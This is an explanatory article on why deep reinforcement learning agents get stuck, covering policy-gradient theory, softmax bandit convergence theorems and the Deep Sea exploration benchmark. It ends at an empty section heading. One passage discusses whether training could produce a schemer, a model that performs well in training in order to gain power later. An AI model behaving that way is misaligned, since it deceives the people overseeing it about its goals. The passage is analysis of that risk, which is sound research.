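# Local optima and exploration failures in deep reinforcement learning

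## What it means for a trained agent to be stuck

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Agents often stop improving while they still perform badly, even though far better behaviour is possible in the same task. Researchers tend to describe such an agent as stuck in a local optimum, or to blame a failure of exploration, but they use both phrases loosely. An agent can get stuck for several different reasons, and what we can infer from its failure depends on the reason.

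### The training loop

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning this rule is a neural network, so changing the network's weights (the numbers inside it) changes the agent's behaviour. The agent follows its policy for an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints that should run as far as possible within a time limit. The situation is the robot's posture and motion, the actions are the forces at its joints, and the reward at each moment could be the distance just covered. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Because the policy chooses partly at random, the return varies between episodes, and training tries to raise its average.

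The training algorithm has to find the small change to the weights that would raise the average return most. The direction of that change is the policy gradient. Calculating it exactly would require averaging over every possible episode, so algorithms estimate it from a batch of episodes that the current policy has just produced. Learning only from the current policy's own behaviour is called on-policy learning.

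Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classic recipe, which he named REINFORCE. In today's usual notation, the algorithm goes back over the episode and, for each step $t$, changes the weights like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network and $\alpha$ for the step size, a small positive number. At step $t$ the agent was in situation $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, to which the policy had given probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction in weight space that most increases the logarithm of that probability, and so makes the action more likely next time. The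 update moves the weights in this direction in proportion to $G_t$. A large positive return pushes the policy strongly towards repeating the action, a small one pushes it weakly, and a negative one pushes it away. Most versions subtract a baseline from $G_t$, typically a running average of recent returns, so that an action becomes more likely only if its return was better than usual.

A single update of this kind is noisy, since one lucky episode can reward a bad action. Williams proved that if all weights share one step size, the average update equals the step size times the policy gradient. But *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the gradient "only a local direction". It identifies which small change helps from the current weights, but does not guarantee where a long series of small changes will end.

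### Actions that never occur

The formula has a term for the action the agent took but none for the alternatives. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in on-policy training, how often an action appears in the data depends on the probability the policy gives it. An action with probability zero produces no data, so no update will favour it.

Actions with a small probability are in nearly the same position. Suppose an agent makes one choice between left, which gives a reward of 0.5, and right, which gives 1. Its probability of going right is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single weight. The policy gradient is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so on average training always moves towards the better action. But if $p$ is one in a million and each update uses a batch of a thousand episodes, about 999 batches in every thousand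 will contain only left. Without a baseline, each of those batches pushes the policy slightly further to the left, because left earned a positive reward.

Williams describes this outcome for a two-action learner of the same family. The learner always settles on a single action, and it may settle on the worse one even though its average movement is always towards the better one. He compares this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can end at the wrong barrier.

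### Local optimum, plateau and low-reward region

A second toy task separates three things that often share one name. The agent now chooses left or right twice. Left both times pays 0.5, right both times pays 1, and one of each pays nothing. If $p$ is the probability of right at each choice, the average return is

$$J(p) = p^2 + 0.5\,(1-p)^2$$

and its slope is $3p - 1$. An agent that always goes left earns 0.5. At $p = 0.1$ the average is 0.415, at $p = 1/3$ it reaches its lowest value of 0.333, and only beyond $p = 2/3$ does it climb back above 0.5, on its way to 1 at $p = 1$.

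Always going left is a local optimum here, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it, although a distant policy is better. The policies with $p$ between 0 and 2/3 form a low-reward region, meaning that they earn less than the current policy and lie between it and a better one. An agent that starts training at $p = 0.1$ goes right twice in about 1 episode out of 100 and collects the full reward. The average update still lowers $p$, because in about 18 episodes out of 100 the agent goes right only once and loses the 0.5. Under the same update rule, an agent that started at $p = 0.5$ would have reached the best policy.

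The low-reward region depends on both the task and the network. Suppose the agent can remember its first choice and has a separate probability of going right again after going right once. Raising that probability never lowers the average return, because an agent that has gone right once can earn a reward only by going right again. The agent can therefore reach the best policy without its average return ever falling, by learning the second step first and then the first step. Training may still not follow this path, since the probability of going right on the first step may be shrinking in the meantime.

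A plateau is a long stretch of training with almost no improvement, after which improvement can resume. The one-choice task produces one when $p$ starts at one in a million. The slope is positive everywhere, so the policy never has to get worse before it gets better, but the average return stays near 0.5 for a very long time before it rises. If an engineer stops the run early, the plateau will look like a local optimum.

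Researchers worried about both shapes long before deep networks. Marvin Minsky's survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 1961, discussed hill-climbing, the method of trying small changes to a machine's settings and moving in whichever direction improves the result. He sketched a version in which many units randomly jitter their own settings and correlate the jitter with the overall score, similar in spirit to REINFORCE. A hill-climber, he wrote, would get trapped on a local peak that is not a satisfactory optimum. For really difficult problems, though, he thought the more fundamental trouble was usually "finding any significant peak at all", while many people took false peaks to be the chief obstacle to machine learning by this method. He attributed the trouble to what he called the "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change in a setting usually makes either no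 difference to performance or a very large one. The landscape then consists mostly of flat tops, on which small steps amount to aimless wandering. Minsky added that hill-climbing might still work if one redefined which solutions count as neighbours, and memory does roughly that in the two-step task.

### Four causes

An agent may be stuck because it never tries the better behaviour, so no update favours it. This is the usual problem with sparse reward, which arrives only after a long and specific sequence of actions, as in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It also arises in language models, where the policy picks the next piece of text and the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct. If the model cannot produce any correct solution to a problem, training on that problem "can no longer make progress", according to *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration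 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that covering the rarest correct solutions by sampling alone would take a prohibitive number of samples.

A misleading policy gradient points away from the better behaviour. Similarly, a two-finger typist who takes up touch typing is slower for weeks, and would go back to two fingers if they judged only by each day's speed. In the two-step task, the gradient is misleading for any agent that starts below $p = 1/3$. The agent may sometimes try the better behaviour and be rewarded for it, but small policy changes toward that behaviour lower the average reward.

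A gradient can point in the right direction but be so small that training ends before the agent improves much. In the one-choice task, a tiny gradient and an unsampled reward are nearly the same problem. With a thousand episodes per update, the agent almost never sees the better action. With unlimited episodes it would see that action in every batch, but the exact gradient would still be only about half a millionth.

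The remaining cause is an unlearned reward, where the agent samples the better behaviour but the network fails to learn it or to keep it. There is less evidence for this cause because a failure to learn a behaviour is easy to mistake for a failure to find it. *POPE* (2026) describes something close to it in a small language model training on hard problems. One attempt to widen exploration raised the model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) without meaningfully increasing the number of problems it could solve. The paper's partial explanation is that the model did not properly fit even the successful attempt in its data.

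Only a misleading gradient involves a low-reward region in the strict sense. When a reward is unsampled, the agent may be able to move towards the better behaviour without losing any reward, but it has not yet done so. When the gradient is tiny, return rises from the start of the path to better behaviour, but only slightly. When a reward is unlearned, the agent has already reached it but has not learned from it. In all four cases the learning curve (average return plotted against training time) goes flat, so the curve alone does not distinguish them.

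One cause can also hide another. In the two-step task, a misleading gradient drives $p$ towards zero, and the agent then stops sampling right-right. Someone who inspected only the end of the run would see that the agent was not sampling the reward, but would miss the low-reward region that caused this.

### The claim in two strengths

The strong version of the claim is that reward-driven training cannot cross a low-reward region to reach something better. The weak version is that it rarely does so without help beyond the task's own reward, such as expert demonstrations, shaped reward (extra reward that guides the agent towards the goal) or a novelty bonus (extra reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely seen).

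For an idealised learner, the strong version is true almost by definition. If every step follows the exact policy gradient and is small enough, the average return never goes down, so the learner cannot pass through policies that earn less. Real training instead estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes, takes steps of finite size, and often includes an entropy term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Williams mentions early experiments with such a term, which he and a colleague tried partly because the plain algorithms tended to converge to local optima. In his leaning random walk, noise can carry a learner to the worse action against the average push, and in principle it could also carry one across a low-reward region. Crossing is much less likely when the region is wide, because the chance that a random walk with a steady lean gets a given distance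 against it shrinks exponentially with the distance. The noise also shrinks as the agent settles on a single way of behaving, because it comes from the policy's own randomness.

The claim matters outside engineering because some researchers worry that training could produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue its own goals. If every path from an ordinary model to a schemer passes through models that earn less reward, then training cannot produce a schemer under the strong version of the claim and is unlikely to under the weak version.

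A single well-documented case of an agent crossing a measured low-reward region without help from the designers would refute the strong version. The weak version is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires cases in which agents got across as well as cases in which they did not, but researchers are more likely to write up an agent that got stuck in an interesting way than one that improved unremarkably. For either version, a stuck agent counts as evidence only if a misleading gradient stopped it.

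## Theorems on policy gradients that stall

On small problems, theorists can write down the exact policy gradient and prove whether a stalled agent would have improved with more training. Most of the theorems concern tabular policies, which keep separate weights for each state, so updating the policy in one state doesn't change it in the others. With exact gradients and training that covers every state, such an agent eventually reaches the optimal policy, but this can take longer than any real training run.

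### The softmax policy and its gradient

The simplest problem is a bandit, a single choice among several arms, each with a fixed average reward. A softmax policy keeps one score $\theta(a)$ for each arm and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

Language models, and most agents with a fixed list of actions, choose by the same formula, with the network supplying the scores. If $r(a)$ is the reward of arm $a$ and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, the exact gradient is

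$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the arm's advantage, or how much its reward exceeds the current average. Because $\pi(a)$ multiplies the advantage, the score of an arm the policy rarely picks hardly changes, however good the arm is.

Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.856. The rates are per unit of training time, which is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, for very small steps.

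| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of score | Rate of change of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.144 | +0.0014 | −0.00035 |
| Favourite | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.044 | +0.0414 | +0.0043 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.05 | −0.856 | −0.0428 | −0.0040 |

The best arm's score rises, but the favourite's rises about 29 times as fast, so the best arm's probability falls. Meanwhile, the average reward rises by about 0.0035 per unit of time. Under these equations, the best arm's probability falls to roughly 0.0015 after a little under 2,000 units, and it takes more than 7,000 units to reach one half.

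This bandit has no low-reward region between the current policy and the best arm. Its average reward is a weighted average of the arms' rewards, so it rises steadily as probability shifts from the other arms to the best one. Gradient ascent still moves away from the best arm at first, because the quickest gain comes from abandoning the worst arm, and the probability this frees goes to the arm the policy already chooses most often.

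With the worst arm gone the gradient never misleads, but it can still be tiny. Take two arms that pay 1 and 0.9, and let $x$ be the probability of the better one. Its rate of change is $0.2\,x^2(1-x)^2$, and the time it needs to climb from $x_0$ to one half is

$$T = \frac{1}{0.2}\left[\frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{1-x_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\right]$$

The waiting time is about 540 units from a starting probability of 0.01 and about 5,060 from 0.001. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability corresponds to a drop of about 2.3 in the score, so the waiting time grows exponentially with the gap between the scores.

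### Convergence without a deadline

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that following the exact softmax gradient eventually reaches the best tabular policy, but gave no convergence rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved one in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). Their argument uses the fact that, in a bandit, the length of the gradient is at least the best arm's probability times the gap between the best possible reward and the average reward. The gradient can therefore vanish only if that gap or the best arm's probability is zero. A softmax policy never gives any arm a probability of exactly zero, and Mei and colleagues showed that the best arm's probability does not drift towards zero during training either. Exact gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy in a bandit with a separate score for each arm.

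The resulting bound on the shortfall after $t$ updates is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability the best arm has at any point in training. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$. (An entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, though towards a slightly different policy.) In the three-arm example $c$ is about 0.0015, so $1/c^2$ is over 400,000. With $K$ arms and equal starting probabilities the best arm never drops below $1/K$, and the bound improves to $5K^2/t$.

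They illustrated the dependence on $c$ with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and two starting policies that both put probability 0.94 on the worst arm. The first policy gave the best arm 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, and it was close to the best policy after 100 updates. The second policy swapped those two probabilities, and training took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best arm. The formula explains the difference, because the best arm's score initially rises nearly six times as fast as the second-best arm's under the first policy, while under the second policy the second-best arm's score initially rises more than four times as fast as the best arm's.

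The same rate holds for tasks with many steps if training episodes start in every possible state with positive probability, a condition that avoids much of the difficulty of exploration. An Atari agent that always starts in the first room does not meet it. Mei and colleagues gave an example of failure without this condition, in which the task is a set of separate bandits and training never visits one of them. The gradient for that bandit is exactly zero, so the agent's policy there never changes. This happens because the agent never samples that bandit's rewards, and it loses nothing on the bandits it does visit.

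### Chains of choices

The two-step task from the introduction (left-left pays 0.5, right-right pays 1) shows how bad the wait can get, even for an agent that remembers its first choice. Let $p$ be the probability of going right first and $q$ the probability of going right again afterwards, and suppose the agent has already learned to follow left with left. The average return is $pq + 0.5(1-p)$. With one weight for each probability, the exact gradient gives

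$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2\,(q - 0.5), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = p\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, $p$ falls. But $q$ rises only at a speed proportional to $p$, since the agent practises the second step only when it has taken the first. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the quantity

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{2q(1-q)}$$

stays constant throughout training, so the lowest value of $p$ follows directly from the start. Starting from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the probability of going right first dips to 0.067 and is back at one half after about 190 units of time. Starting from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, it dips to about $2 \times 10^{-21}$, and the recovery takes more than $10^{21}$ units. The average return never falls along the way, and the agent does reach the best policy, but no real run would last long enough to see it.

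This agent always begins at the first choice, so it violates the condition that training starts everywhere. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that meeting the condition does not remove the problem. They assumed exact gradients, equal starting probabilities for all actions, and episodes that start equally often in every situation. They then built a task with at most three actions per situation in which the shortfall, averaged over situations, stays above 0.07 for at least

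$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates. Here $|S|$ is the number of situations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes a later reward count for less, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. The number of updates thus grows as an exponential of an exponential in that horizon.

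Their task is a chain of situations, or links. At each link, the agent can stop immediately for a reward near 0.5 or continue to earlier links for a reward near 1. Continuing is better only if the agent also acts well at those earlier links, which it does not do at the start of training. The probability of continuing therefore falls until the agent has nearly mastered the link two places earlier, and it recovers only much later. Li and colleagues proved that the number of updates needed to learn each link is at least roughly the number needed two links earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one link takes 1,000 updates, the link two places later takes at least about 32,000, the link two places after that about 5.6 million, and the link two places further on about 13 billion.

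Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard and do not give numbers for the constants, so the theorem shows that such slow convergence can happen but does not estimate how often it does. The theorem also covers only one update rule. The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step so that rare actions do not learn more slowly, has an upper bound on the number of steps it needs to converge that does not depend on the number of situations. Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO, a widely used related algorithm.

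Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, attribute part of the slowness to the need to unlearn earlier updates. In a chain, the best action now depends on what the agent will do later, so early training often pushes a choice the wrong way and later training must push it back. They proved that after $n$ updates towards one of two actions, the ordinary gradient needs more than $n$ opposite updates to undo them. Their proposed replacement, which pushes towards whichever action currently looks best, needs at most $2 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1 + 2\alpha n)$. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs at most 78 updates to undo 10,000. However, they note that this rule is incompatible with gradients estimated from samples.

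### What sampling changes

An agent that estimates the natural policy gradient from samples can keep choosing a worse arm and never try the better one. When it samples an arm, the simple version of this rule divides the reward by the arm's probability and adds the result, times the step size, to the arm's score. Suppose the step size is 1 and two equally likely arms give rewards of 1 and 0.5. If the agent draws the worse arm first, that arm's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and further draws of it raise the probability to 0.84, then 0.91, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of all these draws gives a 24% chance that the agent never tries the better arm, however long it trains.

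*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this danger with the committal rate. If an agent by chance samples the same arm at every step, and the probability of choosing any other arm then shrinks like $1/t^{\kappa}$, the arm's committal rate is $\kappa$. The paper proves that an algorithm can find the best arm with certainty only if its committal rate is small on every inferior arm.

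An agent's chance of drawing the wrong arm forever is the product of that arm's probabilities at every step. If those probabilities are $1 - 1/4$, $1 - 1/9$, $1 - 1/16$ and so on, the product is one half, so half of all runs never leave the wrong arm. If they are $1 - 1/2$, $1 - 1/3$, $1 - 1/4$ and so on, the product is zero, so the agent is certain to try another arm eventually. Under the ordinary softmax gradient without a baseline, the arm's probability approaches 1 at the second, slower rate, so the method avoids this particular failure.

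Most textbooks present the baseline as a way to reduce noise in the gradient. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, argued that noise and the curvature of the objective do not determine how learning proceeds in bandits and reinforcement learning, contrary to standard optimisation theory. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) made this point precise for the sampled natural policy gradient. With the policy's average reward as a baseline, the algorithm reaches the best policy at a rate of $1/t$, even though its gradient estimates have unbounded variance with or without the baseline. The baseline changes how aggressive the updates are. In the two-arm example, the average reward is always above 0.5, so with this baseline, drawing the worse arm would lower its score.

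Noise in the gradient estimate could also help an agent escape a bad policy, but it shrinks as the policy settles on one arm. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that the average softmax gradient shrinks at the same time, which leaves almost nothing to move the agent. They proposed an estimator that changes only the sampled arm's score, in proportion to reward minus baseline. Random variation in the reward then shifts that score until the agent starts sampling other arms again. In their tests on bandits and larger tasks, this estimator coped much better with policies that had concentrated on poor actions. They note that pretraining on a different task can leave a policy in that state.

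### Removing the terms that feed the trap

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, return to the three-arm problem and call its mechanism self-trapping. They use "corner" for a policy that puts almost all its probability on one arm, the favourite. Near a wrong corner, arms worse than the favourite pull the average reward down, which gives the favourite a positive advantage. Because the favourite's probability is near 1, its score then rises at almost the full rate. Arms better than the favourite have the opposite effect and help the policy leave the corner.

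Their remedy multiplies each arm's term in the gradient by a weight

$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(r(a)-\bar r)\,\times\,(-\ln \pi(a))}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The factor $-\ln\pi(a)$ is large for rare arms, so a rare arm with a negative advantage gets a weight close to zero. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule simply drops every arm with a negative advantage. Mei and Osband proved that this limiting rule converges to the best policy in bandits and in tabular tasks where every situation remains reachable, again at a rate of $1/t$.

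They also bounded the time the policy spends near a wrong corner by

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{favourite})}{\pi_0(\text{best})}$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best arm and the favourite, $\varepsilon_0$ is the starting probability of everything except the favourite, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The bound requires the best arm to hold at least $1/K$ of $\varepsilon_0$. They describe the escape time as logarithmic, against a potentially exponential one for the ordinary gradient.

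That description is too generous because $\varepsilon_0$ also appears in the denominator, outside the logarithm. In the two-arm example with a starting probability of 0.01, the limiting rule takes about 576 units to raise the better arm's probability to one half, slightly longer than the 540 the ordinary gradient takes. The rule corrects a misleading gradient, but with only two arms there is no third arm to mislead it. The gradient is still tiny because the better arm is as rare as before.

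In simulations with rewards of 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, the ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster than $1/\Delta$, while the new rule's grew roughly in proportion to it. (The paper gives the starting probabilities as about 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, but the scores it lists, −1, 5 and 1, work out to 0.002, 0.98 and 0.018.) In a second experiment, a small neural network classified images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Mei and Osband first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it on the reward for 10,000 steps. The ordinary gradient did worse the longer the pretraining lasted, while the new rule's final error was about the same in every case.

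### When situations share weights

No tabular theorem covers that neural network, and Mei and Osband give an example in which sharing weights makes their rule fail. The agent faces one of two equally likely situations. A risky action gives a reward of 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and the alternative always gives 0. A single weight sets the probability $p$ of the risky action in both situations. The average reward is $-45p$, so the best choice is $p = 0$, which the ordinary gradient reaches. The limiting rule drops the large negative term, and its update becomes $5p(1-p)(1-11p)$, which is zero at $p = 1/11$. Training converges to that value and stays there, with an average reward of about −4.1.

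The ordinary gradient can also trap a policy permanently when weights are shared. One example is the forgetful agent in the two-step task, which uses one probability for both choices. The same can happen in a bandit with three arms that pay 0.9, 0 and 1, if a single weight $\theta$ sets their probabilities in proportion to $e^{-\theta}$, 1 and $e^{\theta}$. If $\theta$ starts below about −0.16, the policy converges to the arm that pays 0.9. To reach the best arm from there, the policy's average reward would first have to fall to about 0.63.

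Building on an earlier theorem, Aouali and Sakhi (2026) show in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions when the scores are linear functions of a shared set of features. Unlike the training loop described so far, their off-policy learner gathers no new data as it improves. It works from a fixed log of actions chosen by an older policy, as a recommendation service might, and reweights the logged rewards to estimate how a new policy would do.

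Their proof, however, requires only that this estimate be a weighted sum of action probabilities, and the true average reward of a bandit has the same form. The shared features seem to create the maxima, so an on-policy learner with the same features should face them too. Aouali and Sakhi also prove that training can stall for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. That result does not depend on shared features, because their proof gives every action its own score.

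*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives weaker guarantees for policies with shared weights than for tabular policies. These guarantees allow for the possibility that no setting of the weights represents the best policy, and they depend on how well the training data cover the relevant situations. Deep networks share weights across nearly everything they do, which can also slow learning without creating a local optimum, an effect called ray interference.

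### Trapped for ever, or only slow

| Setting | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, exact gradient, training starts everywhere | Mei and colleagues | Slow, always reaches the best policy |
| The same, on a chain built to be hard | Li and colleagues | Slow beyond any practical limit |
| Separate weights, but training never visits some situations | Mei and colleagues | Permanent in those situations |
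| Sampled updates that commit too quickly | *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* | Permanent in some runs |
| Gated gradient with a shared weight | Mei and Osband | Permanent |
| Scores linear in shared features | Aouali and Sakhi | Permanent, with many possible traps |

Only the last permanent trap in the table involves a low-reward region. The unvisited situation and the hasty sampler are cases of unsampled reward, and the gated rule gets stuck because it no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. The theorems therefore support the strong claim only where weights are shared and the learner follows the gradient exactly in small steps. Neural networks share weights, but these results show only that a trap can exist in a suitably chosen problem. They do not show how common such traps are in a network with millions of weights, or whether sampled updates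 of ordinary size would escape them.

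## Small test problems with a low-reward region in the way

Researchers study local optima on small problems designed so that an agent must go through lower rewards to reach the best behaviour. Agents often fail these tests, but the lower rewards are only part of the reason.

### Deep Sea

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) presents a set of small tests that each target one ability. Its exploration test, Deep Sea, takes place on a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and each move left gives 0. An agent that moves right at all $N$ steps also receives a reward of 1 at the bottom, for a return of 0.99, while an agent that always moves left has a return of 0. Which of the two actions moves the agent right varies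 at random from cell to cell but stays fixed during training, so the agent can't learn a general rule such as "always take the second action".

Suppose for simplicity that the agent moves right with the same probability $p$ in every cell. It makes $Np$ right moves on average and finds the treasure with probability $p^N$, so its average return and the slope of that return are

$$J(p) = p^N - 0.01\,p, \qquad J'(p) = N p^{N-1} - 0.01$$

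At $p = 0.5$ and $N = 10$, the slope is $0.0195 - 0.01$, which is positive, so training moves the agent towards the treasure. With the same $p$ and $N = 20$, the first term shrinks to 0.00004 and the slope is almost exactly $-0.01$, so training moves the agent away from the treasure. The slope is negative for every $p$ below $(0.01/N)^{1/(N-1)}$, which is 0.67 for $N = 20$.

| Steps | Gradient points to the treasure above $p$ = | Lowest average return | Return is back to 0 at $p$ = | Chance that random play finds the treasure |
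|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | −0.0042 | 0.60 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.0064 | 0.78 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 50 | 0.84 | −0.0082 | 0.91 | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion |

The low-reward region is wide but extremely shallow. However long the chain, the agent can never lose more than 0.01 on the way to a prize of 0.99. (The depth is a design choice. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses a version that also pays the agent for each left move, which makes the region deeper.)

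If we drop the cost of moving right, the low-reward region disappears, because $p^N$ rises everywhere, but the 20-step problem barely gets easier. The slope at $p = 0.5$ is now positive but only 0.00004, and random play still finds the treasure about once in a million episodes. In the 10,000 episodes that the Behaviour Suite allows, a random agent would have about a 1% chance of finding it. So agents fail on a long Deep Sea mainly because they never sample the reward. The misleading gradient makes this worse by reducing how often they move right.

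As in the two-step task, an agent with a separate probability for each cell could avoid the loss by learning the last right move first and working back to the start.

The gradient mostly fails to lead the agent along this route. If all probabilities start at one half and $N = 20$, the exact gradient pushes the policy to the left in the first nine cells on the path and to the right in the last eleven. But a random agent reaches the tenth cell on the path only once in 512 episodes and the last one once in 524,288, so it almost never reaches the cells where training would teach it the correct move.

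### Which agents fail

Osband and colleagues ran three agents on grids from 10 to 50 steps long. A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, failed to scale to the longer grids. So did DQN, which learns a value for each action (an estimate of the total reward that will follow it), usually takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally takes a random one. Bootstrapped DQN, a variant of DQN built for exploration, kept solving the problem as the grids got longer.

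DQN still fails with tuned hyperparameters. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) compared three automatic tuning methods, and none found settings that solved the larger grids. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices spread out, doesn't help much either. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), soft Q-learning, which includes such a bonus, failed on large grids. A high-entropy agent still makes an independent random choice at every step, so its chance of getting 50 in a row right is negligible.

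The clearest evidence that Deep Sea is hard even without a low-reward region comes from a version that gives no reward. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a 50-by-50 grid an agent visits in 500,000 steps (10,000 episodes). Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores only by keeping its choices random, covered little of the grid.

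### Optimism and randomised values

The methods that solve Deep Sea make the agent commit to a direction for a whole episode. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value networks, each on a different random resample of the agent's experience. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one network and follows it to the end. A later version adds a fixed random network to each value network, so that their value estimates continue to differ for cells the agent has not visited.

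If one of the networks overrates the cells on the right, the agent heads right all the way down. When it finds no reward there, the estimates for those cells fall, and another unvisited region then has the highest estimate. The agent therefore explores the grid's cells, at most 2,500 when $N = 50$, instead of relying on chance to find a rewarding sequence among the $2^{50}$ possible sequences of moves. Optimism has the same effect more directly, by giving every unvisited cell a high value from the start.

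An agent that overestimates the value of unvisited cells can get through the low-reward region because it picks whichever action its estimates rate highest. It keeps moving right despite the small penalty until experience corrects the estimates or it finds the treasure. A policy-gradient learner responds only to the rewards it has already collected, which on a long grid are all penalties.

Two methods from 2026 solve chains of 50 steps. The one in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) uses a single network. Before each episode, the algorithm trains the network on a mixture of real moves and 50 invented ones, each leading from one random cell to another with a random reward between 0 and 1, then freezes it until the episode ends. The invented rewards raise the values of unvisited cells, and they count for less as the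 agent's real experience produces surprises.

On 20 steps, all ten runs of Vashishtha's method succeeded, after 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for Bootstrapped DQN with the added random networks. Plain DQN failed in all ten runs, as did Vashishtha's method without the invented moves. On 50 steps, the method needed 1,925 episodes on average over six runs. The number of episodes needed for $N$ steps grew roughly as $N^{1.45}$, while random play would need about $2^N$.

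Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, designed their method for tasks that change during training. It repeatedly picks random states and pulls the values there towards a fixed baseline, so that outdated estimates fade. With $\eta$ as the forgetting rate and $b$ as the baseline, the update for a sampled state $s'$ and every action $a$ is

$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s',a) + \eta\, b$$

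If the bonus $b$ is about as high as the best possible return, unvisited states become attractive, and the method becomes optimistic exploration. The bonus starts large and shrinks over the first half of training. In five runs per grid size, the method solved Deep Sea reliably up to 50 steps and occasionally up to 70, and it beat Bootstrapped DQN from 30 steps upwards.

Current methods reliably manage about 50 steps. I would not rely on that number for larger problems, because both methods draw random states from a complete list of the valid ones and use the size of the largest reward.

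Störck and colleagues point out that the valid states are hard to list when the agent sees images. Small changes to the test also matter. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) reports that Bootstrapped DQN performs significantly worse on a noisy version of Deep Sea, where moves to the right sometimes fail. Diaz-Bone and colleagues built the same idea of randomised values into SAC, but it did little to improve coverage of their reward-free grid.

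Under the weak version of the claim, optimism counts as help beyond the task's own reward, although it contains no information about where the treasure is.

### The car that learns to stand still

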